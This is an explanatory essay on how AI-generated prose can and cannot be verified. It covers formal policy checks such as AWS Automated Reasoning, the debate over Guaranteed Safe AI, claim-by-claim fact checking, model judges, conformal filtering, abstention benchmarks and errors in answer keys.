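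A vague word can cause a contradiction if someone formalizes it carelessly. The ancient paradox of the heap, applied to libraries, starts from three statements that all seem true:

1. A library with a million books is large.
2. Removing one book never turns a large library into one that isn't large.
3. A library with one book isn't large.

Applying the second statement 999,999 times to the first proves that a library with one book is large, which contradicts the third. Given this contradiction, a checker would accept a proof of any claim.

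One solution is to fix the threshold. If "large" means a floor area above 5,000 square metres, the claim that a library is large can be proved from a survey of the building. But this changes what the claim means, since a library of 4,990 square metres no longer counts as large even though a visitor wouldn't notice the difference.

Another solution treats the threshold as uncertain. In one of Égré's illustrations, the threshold for "tall" follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then has a 50% chance of exceeding it, and a man of 185 cm has an 84% chance. A program can verify this arithmetic, but the result is a probability instead of true or false, and someone still has to choose the curve.

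Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is. One view, epistemicism, is that "large" has an exact boundary that nobody knows. The claim about the library would then be definitely true or false, but nobody could write the right specification. Mahtani (2018) says in *Vagueness* that we have to look to logic and mathematics to find precise terms.

Calling something "best" involves a judgement about what matters. Égré notes that a word like "good" leaves open which qualities count and how to combine them. If a library scores 9 out of 10 for quiet and 4 for opening hours, while a café scores 5 and 9, which one is best depends on how much weight each quality gets.

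| Weight on quiet | Weight on hours | Library | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 60% | 6.0 | 7.4 |

A checker can confirm both rows. Someone who needs silence will prefer the library and someone who works at night will prefer the café, and neither is mistaken. Égré calls this permissible disagreement. We can prove only that the library is best for someone who weighs the criteria in a particular way, which is a narrower claim than the model made.

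### True answers that mislead

People also communicate things that their sentences don't state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* (2005) defines an implicature as something meant, implied or suggested that is distinct from what is said. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study such cases systematically.

In a standard example, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a petrol station round the corner. The driver will assume that it is open, since the remark would otherwise be pointless. But the sentence doesn't entail this, and the passer-by could add "but it's closed today" without contradiction.

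Suppose a user asks "Where can I study this Sunday?" and a model answers "The city library is open on Sundays." If the library is closed this Sunday for repairs, the answer may still be true of the normal schedule, but the user will make a wasted trip. A formalization of the sentence alone would leave out the implied claim that the library is open this Sunday. A translator could add that claim, but only by working out what the user wanted to know.

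An answer can also be true but mislead by omission or fail to address the question. Suppose a wheelchair user asks whether the library is a good place to study. The model correctly replies that the library has 200 desks and free internet access, but doesn't mention that the only entrance has steps. Or the user asks when the library closes today, and the model replies that it opened in 1911. Each sentence in these replies could have a valid proof, and so could each whole reply, because joining true sentences with "and" gives a true sentence. But neither reply would belong to any sensible set of acceptable answers.

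A specification can require a relevant answer to a narrow question. For example, it can require that the answer to "Is the library open on this date?" be "yes" or "no" and match the calendar. For an open-ended request, a similar requirement would be something like "mention every fact that would change the reader's decision". Formalizing that would require a precise description of the reader's needs, which the reader may not have mentioned.

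### Checking answers against a written policy

These problems are smaller when a question concerns a written set of rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a chatbot's answers against a document such as a refund policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works, using an invented policy on park admission.

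First, a language model translates the document into variables and rules. One variable records whether the visit is in the low season, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 75% of the regular fee. The customer can read the rules in structured English, test them on examples and correct them.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion, using only the policy's variables. A solver checks whether the translations are logically equivalent. By default all three have to agree. The solver then compares the result with the rules and returns a verdict. The main ones are:

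| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and the premises |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the rules and the premises |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion is possible but doesn't follow |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations don't agree enough |
| No translation | The text doesn't fit the policy's variables |

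In the park example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says she doesn't have enough. The 40% senior discount lowers the $37.50 low-season fee to $22.50, a $10 processing fee raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than she has.

But the policy also lets visitors buy credits for 60 cents each and spend each one as a dollar. The discount is then only 25%, which makes the fee $38.125 before tax. The visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, she spends $35.34, so she can afford the visit. Two Claude models from 2025 wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver returned "satisfiable" and showed one case with credits and one without.

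In ordinary English, the chatbot's "no" is wrong, because the visitor has a way to get in. The verdict is weaker because the translation treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, whereas the visitor was asking whether any choice would work. So even here, the result depends on how the translators read "can".

Real policies contain harder problems. An and colleagues formalized an airline's refund policy, which says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but not whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. The policy also says early on that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The automatic translation didn't treat these as exceptions, so it produced one rule denying a refund to a passenger who was refused boarding and another granting it. The service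 flagged the contradiction as "impossible". A person then had to correct the rules, and the whole revision took several hours.

A valid verdict covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might judge this valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. The rule might be

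HasDoctorsNote → MaySubmitLate

where the arrow means "if, then". All three translators could set HasDoctorsNote to true, and the conclusion would follow. Their agreement doesn't expose the problem, because they all have to use the same variables. Adding a variable for genuine notes would fix this case, but not that of a genuine note about another student or another week. AWS also warns that the service ignores text unrelated to the policy and can't tell whether an answer is off-topic, so it wouldn't catch a reply that misses the question.

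### What the "99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when the service became generally available in August 2025. The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), used a similar phrase. Neither defines the measure or describes a test.

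The research behind the service reports a figure above 99%, but for a different quantity. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in the first version of the paper, call it soundness. An and colleagues, in a later version, define it as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The test covered 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Most of the incorrect answers were correct ones that had been altered, for example by deleting a condition. The service used automatically translated rules that nobody had corrected. It wrongly approved 10 answers, so its soundness was 99.4%.

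It also approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), and its accuracy across all decisions was 42.4%. A program that approved nothing would have had a soundness of 100%.

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% | 42.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 50.2% |
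| Language model as judge, three votes that all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% | 83.8% |
| Approving nothing | 100% | 0% | No approvals | 33.0% |

For a user who sees the word "valid", the most relevant column is the share of approvals that were wrong. That share is 5.6%, nearly ten times the 0.6% a reader might infer from the soundness figure. It is close to the 7.6% for the unanimous language model judge, and with only 179 approvals the difference could be due to chance.

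That share also depends on how often the chatbot is right. About two-thirds of the answers in the test were correct. At the same rates, about a third of all approvals would be wrong if only 20% of the answers had been correct, and about 1% if 90% had been.

An and colleagues defend their choice of measure by arguing that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often any request will lead to a wrong approval, and that it can revise answers that aren't approved or pass them to a person. This is reasonable for a bank or an insurer, where a false promise does more harm than a delay. They also say that soundness is incomplete on its own because a system can score better by not approving answers, which isn't clear from the advertised phrase "accuracy at detecting correct responses".

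Human correction of the rules seems to help. For the airline's policy, it removed both wrong approvals among 62 test cases and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5%. But the test was small, and people had already used about two-thirds of the cases while correcting the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) introduced tools to automate some of this work and noted that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

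The service can also return its reasons for rejecting an answer to the chatbot. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of this feedback raised the share of answers it judged valid from 9% to 46%. The same service judged the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show how many were correct.

Translation from natural language into logic remains unreliable. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*. The best small model, which they had trained for the task, produced a formula equivalent to the reference on 44% of first attempts. Given ten attempts per sentence, it succeeded at least once for 55% of the sentences.

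### Can a formal model stand in for the world?

A policy is already a text, so a solver can compare an answer with it directly. A claim about what will happen in the world first needs a formal description of the relevant part of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building such descriptions. In their approach, a world model describes the effects of an AI system's output, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

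Critics doubt that such proofs would guarantee much about the real world. Andrew Dickson, whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes, argues that they will apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of it. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a formal guarantee about the design of its software, but not about the landing or even about whether a transistor in the computer was defective.

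In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that time analysing the dangers directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it can be right without predicting the temperature. The aim is a model that allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for much that can't. The argument then has two premises:

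1. Everything that can really happen is possible in the model.
2. Nothing that is possible in the model violates the specification.

It follows that nothing that can really happen violates the specification. A proof can establish the second premise, but the first is a claim about the world and needs observation and scientific knowledge. The reply weakens the demand for precision, but it doesn't remove the gap that Hatfield-Dodds describes.

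Dickson argued that predicting harm would require simulating a whole human body. The reply uses the example of a dangerous virus, and suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect a person. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as Automated Reasoning checks rejects many correct answers. The test's specification is narrower than "harmless", because DNA can also code for a toxin that harms people without infecting them. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept like "harm" is necessarily incomplete.

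The reply also proposes monitoring a system in use and switching to a safer backup when observations don't match the model. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee is conditional on the model, and monitoring can show when the model has failed. His request for a working demonstration is more reasonable. He considers it unrealistic to expect models that cover everything that can happen and are still narrow enough to prove anything useful.

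Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, defends a more modest use in another comment. A DNA synthesis machine could reject any sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board. Being on the list is easy to specify, unlike being safe for humans. The proof would show that the machine makes only sequences on the list, and the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

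The two sides largely agree that prose is hard to specify formally. The reply says that guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the approach for areas where the science is well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

### What can be specified now

A text is easiest to specify when its terms have agreed definitions, its inputs are recorded and someone has the authority to settle unclear cases. Rules, calculations, database queries and narrow contracts often meet these conditions.

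| Text | What a specification can require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's refund rule | Refunds for cancelled orders go to the original payment method | Whether the order record is right |
| A calculation | The total equals the listed prices plus 10% tax | Whether the prices are right |
| A database query | The result lists every library branch with Sunday hours, and no others | Whether the database is up to date |
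| A clause on late payment | The buyer owes 2% extra if payment arrives after 30 June | Whether the seller made "reasonable efforts" to deliver |
| Advice, a summary or a review | The text has fewer than 300 words and quotes its source exactly | Whether it is fair, useful and complete |

The refund rule comes from *interwhen* (2026), which describes a system that turns such rules into programs, using Lean for some of them. The programs check an AI agent's actions while it works. To apply the refund rule, a model only has to extract the order number, the payment method and the destination of the refund.

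Legal text is harder, even when it consists of rules. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English requirements into a logic for sequences of events, such as "the driver stops before entering the junction". Its main difficulty with driving law was that the law referred to things for which the system had no basic statement. The doctor's note had the same problem on a smaller scale. *NeuroSTAR* also removed 48% of the examples in existing benchmarks because they were ambiguous or inconsistent, so even sentences that people had chosen for formalization often had no single clear translation.

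A precise rule can still differ from what its author wanted. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied the rules that control who can open which files in a cloud system. These rules are written in a formal language, yet administrators often struggle to confirm that they permit exactly what was intended. A tool that summarized the permitted requests raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of one task.

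Many documents mix precise rules with looser language. A lease might let the landlord end the contract if the rent is 30 days late and the tenant has ignored "reasonable" reminders. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) proposes a language for such documents, in which a solver handles the logical structure and a language model evaluates the parts that remain in English. For the lease, the solver could prove that the landlord may end the contract if both conditions are met. The language model would still have to judge whether the reminders were reasonable, and it can be wrong.

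## How can prose be checked without a proof?

People usually check prose by comparing it with evidence, and programs can do the same. A program can look up each claim in an answer, use another model to judge the whole answer, or delete the claims that seem doubtful. The model being checked can also decline to answer. None of these methods gives the certainty of a proof, and how well they work depends heavily on the evidence the checker has.

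### Checking one claim at a time

The main method is what *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) calls decompose-then-verify. In its fullest form it has four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, each of which evidence could support or contradict.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search an encyclopedia, the web or another source for evidence about each claim.
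4. Label each claim supported, contradicted or undecided.

Suppose a user in the invented town of Riverton asks, "Where can I study this Sunday?" A model replies, "The city library is on Mill Street. It opened in 1911, has 200 desks and is open on Sundays."

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Riverton city library is on Mill Street | The address on the library's website | Supported |
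| The Riverton city library opened in 1911 | An entry in the city archive | Supported |
| The Riverton city library has 200 desks | The library's annual report | Supported |
| The Riverton city library is open on Sundays | A current timetable with no Sunday hours | Contradicted |

Three of the four claims have support, so the answer scores 75%. But the false claim is the only one that answers the question. If the library had instead opened in 1912 and were open on Sundays, the answer would still score 75%, but the user could rely on it. The original answer would also score 75% if the program had found no timetable and labelled the last claim undecided. Adding four more true facts about the building would raise the score to 88% without making the answer more useful.

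Splitting can introduce new errors. Suppose an answer says that a library closed in 1962 because of a flood. A program might split this into "The library closed in 1962" and "There was a flood in 1962" and find support for both, even if the library closed for lack of money. Rewriting can also introduce errors, because a wrong guess about what a word like "it" refers to produces a claim that isn't in the answer. DnDScore, a 2025 method that *TriQua* (2026) cites, combines splitting with such rewriting.

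Sewon Min and colleagues popularized checking prose one fact at a time with FActScore in 2023. They split model-written biographies into short facts and checked each against Wikipedia, which supported only 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which uses a language model to search the web for evidence on each fact. SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76 of them. If those 100 were typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts, plus any on which it made the same mistake as the annotators.

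Many of these tools use only two labels. The grading instructions in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), which follow FActScore, require the checking model to answer "No" both when the source contradicts a claim and when the source doesn't mention it. A low score can therefore mean that the answer is false or that the source is incomplete. An accurate biography of a little-known scientist could score badly just because her Wikipedia article is short.

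Much recent work tries to make the method cheaper. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two such systems. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and verify all the claims in about one pass. FaStFact first uses the model's own confidence to settle some claims, which reduces the number of searches. *EAVer* (2026) also uses confidence to limit searches. It groups claims by subject and searches only if the group contains a claim of medium or low confidence. This saves money, but the system may never search for evidence on a false claim that the model rates as certain, and stable errors are often of this kind.

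Small error rates also add up over a long answer. *EAVer*'s collection of worked examples contains 19,334 claims from 1,447 checks, or about 13 per check. If a program has an independent 95% chance of labeling each claim correctly, it has only a 51% chance of getting all 13 right.

### Asking another model to judge

A model judge is a language model that reads an answer and gives a verdict on it. The judge may also read a source document or a reference answer, which is one the graders already accept as correct.

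Judges agree closely with humans when they only have to compare an answer with a known correct one. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that saw the correct answers agreed with a human annotator 98.0% of the time on questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of the time on questions with several.

For open-ended requests, a reference helps less. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open judges on five datasets. The judges gave the right verdict 79.1% of the time using the best method with a reference, and 72.3% using the best method without one. Weaker judges gained the most. The instructions mattered too, since the worst method with a reference reached 74.0%.

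A reference can even make a judge worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges given different evidence on two tasks. The first used 500 pairs from a task with known answers. In the second, FRANK, the judge had to find sentences in news summaries that the original article doesn't support. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong items, so guessing scores 0.5.

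| What the judge saw | Task with known answers | FRANK summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text to be judged | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| The source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| A reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| The source text and a reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

For questions with known answers, the reference was the best evidence. On FRANK, it was useless alone, and adding it to the article lowered the judge's score from 0.769 to 0.618. A question may have one right answer, but a reference summary is only one of many good summaries of an article. The judge marked correct sentences as unsupported when they covered something the reference left out, even though the article supported them.

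FRANK also gives a recent error rate for claim checking under good conditions, since the judge had the right document and didn't need to search. Even then, the judge's precision was 0.739, so about a quarter of the sentences it flagged were fine.

A judge's own knowledge can interfere with its verdict, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies this in judges that are supposed to follow a reference. For example, a judge may reject a correct answer if the reference names a prime minister who took office after the judge's training data ends.

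*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges are often better at recognizing correct answers than at spotting incorrect ones. It proposes that the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. A judge that is confident in a wrong answer will then mark correct answers as wrong, so the paper recommends the method mainly for subjects where the judge is accurate. If the judge and the model it is checking make the same mistake, as often happens, the judge will approve it.

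### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal methods turn rough confidence scores into a guarantee about the error rate. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied them to language model answers in 2024. Their method deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the chance that any unsupported claim remains is at most α, a level the user chooses.

The method needs a calibration set of n questions, with model answers whose claims someone has already labelled. A program gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 1, such as the share of other sampled answers that contain it. For calibration answer i, let rᵢ be the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if every claim has support. Deleting all claims that score rᵢ or less would remove every unsupported claim from that answer. The threshold t for new answers is

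t = the k-th smallest of r₁, …, rₙ, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The program keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above t. The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose nine calibration answers have r values of 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. If α is 20%, then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and t is the eighth smallest value, 0.70. If the new question resembles the nine calibration questions, its r is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten values. It exceeds t only in ninth or tenth place, so the chance that an unsupported claim survives is 20%.

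The table applies this rule to the answer about the Riverton library, using invented scores. If α is 10%, then k is 9 and t rises to 0.90.

| Claim | Score | α = 20% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is on Mill Street | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
| It has 200 desks | 0.85 | Keep | Delete |
| It is open on Sundays (false) | 0.65 | Delete | Delete |
| It opened in 1911 | 0.60 | Delete | Delete |

At both levels, the filter removes the false claim along with at least one true one. What remains is accurate but leaves out where the user can study on Sunday. When α is 5%, k is 10 but there are only nine values, so the program has to delete everything. An α of 5% requires at least 19 calibration answers.

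An empty reply always meets the guarantee because it contains no unsupported claims. So poor confidence scores don't break the guarantee, but they raise the threshold, which makes the filter delete many true claims. When the scores come from agreement between samples, stable errors raise the threshold, because a false claim that appears in every sample gets the highest possible score.

The guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose α is 10% and users ask 1,000 questions, 900 about well-known topics and 100 about obscure ones. If, after filtering, 45 of the answers about well-known topics and 55 of those about obscure topics still contain an unsupported claim, the overall rate is 10%. But a user who asks only about obscure topics would find unsupported claims in more than half of the answers. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so one small, unlucky set can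 give a threshold that is too low.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) deliberately broke this assumption by setting the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to claims from an open-source model. It then compared the results with those from a calibration set of 50 questions answered by the open-source model. The mismatch affected whether the guarantee held, so a company that replaces its model needs to calibrate again.

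Changing only the settings can cause a similar failure. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, varying the temperature and the quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer digits). Evaluations that used the same settings for calibration and testing substantially overstated how reliable the models were once the settings changed, even on the same kind of questions. A conformal guarantee, like a claim of repeatability, therefore has to include a list of the conditions that were held fixed.

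### Declining to answer

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure how often models guess instead of abstaining. The questions ask for facts in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

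The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers incorrectly, out of those it does not answer correctly. A model that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and the other 10 incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 1% of its answers are wrong. A model that never answers has a rate of 0%.

The benchmark's net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals do neither. The table shows results from late October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives most of the published figures. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the published ones, assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

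| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ~5% | ~37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | ~17% | ~17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ~2% | ~50% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ~22% | ~10% | ~69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gave many more right answers and about ten times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

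Newer models do not always abstain more. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% in October. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models changed in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. The questions have changed somewhat since then, but Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is only five points higher, so most of the rise in the net score from 13 to 54 must come from guessing less.

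A user can't tell from a low hallucination rate which answers are wrong. Of Carbon's answers that were either right or wrong, about 7% were wrong, and those may look just like the right ones.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Most of the error rates in this section depend on someone having labelled the answers correctly, which becomes harder to assume as models improve.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They rewrote the problems to ask for numbers so that they wouldn't need a model judge, which could make mistakes when comparing the many equivalent forms of a formula. One problem originally asked for a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material.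 The revised version gave the particle's speed, two possible masses and the material's properties, and asked for the two rates. A model is very unlikely to reach such numbers by guessing.

GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 answers right. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The experts corrected these, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. An automated review also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the final grading key accepts more than one answer for them.

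The researchers found these mistakes because a strong model disagreed with the key. If a model and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. Some experts used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Errors in the answer key matter most when testing the best models. Suppose 4% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and a model matches none of them. If the model is truly right on 60% of the questions, most of its apparent errors are real. If it is right on 99%, about four in five of its apparent errors come from the key. A perfect model would score 96%, and any model that scored higher would have reproduced some of the key's mistakes.

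Other tests have had similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded physics answers, which exposed broken evaluations and showed that leading models were close to the maximum score on major benchmarks. In its October update to AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

### When checking costs as much as answering

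Checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of running a program, passing a proof to Lean and clicking on a link to see whether the page exists. Other tasks take almost as much work to check as to do. To check a translation thoroughly, someone has to work out how they would translate the text. To check a number that a model copied from a table in a PDF, someone has to open the file, find the table and read the number.

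Suppose a translator needs d minutes to translate a page and c minutes to check a model's version, and the model's version is good enough with probability p. If the translator starts again whenever it isn't, the average time with the model is

c + (1 − p) × d

Using a model and checking its answer saves time only if c is less than p × d, where c is the time the check takes, p is the probability that the answer is correct, and d is the time it takes to do the task by hand. If translating a text takes 30 minutes and the model succeeds 80% of the time, the check has to take less than 24 minutes. A translator who corrects a faulty version instead of starting again would save more time. Skipping the check saves the most time, but the translator then bears the full risk of any errors.

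*LLM's Verification Problem* points out that using a second model to check the first can be circular. If checking a translation is about as hard as producing it, there is little reason to trust the checker more than the translator. The second model helps most when it has information the first lacked, such as the source document or a reference answer.

When there are many similar answers, a person can check a random sample instead. Suppose a model extracts one number from each of a million PDFs, and a person checks 300 of them and finds no errors. If the true error rate were above 1%, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time, so the rate is probably below 1%. But up to 10,000 of the numbers could still be wrong, and the person wouldn't know which ones. That may be good enough for calculating an average across all the files, but not for paying a million individual invoices.

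The table compares the methods. Agreement between runs and logical checks against a written policy can add to them where they apply.

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim checking | The checker found support for each claim in its sources | The sources are right, and the program split and labelled the claims correctly | Omissions, broken links between claims, and how much each claim matters |
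| Model judge with a reference | The judge considers the answer consistent with the reference | The reference is right and covers what an acceptable answer can contain | Errors in the reference |
| Model judge without a reference | Another model approves the answer | The judge knows the subject | Mistakes that both models make |
| Conformal filtering | On average, at most a share α of filtered answers contain an unsupported claim | New questions, the model and its settings resemble those used for calibration | High error rates on particular topics, and useful claims that the filter deleted |
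| Abstention | The model tends to decline instead of guessing | Real questions resemble those in the test | Confident errors |
| Random sample checked by a person | An estimate of the error rate in the whole collection | The sample is random and the person checks it correctly | Which of the unchecked answers are wrong |
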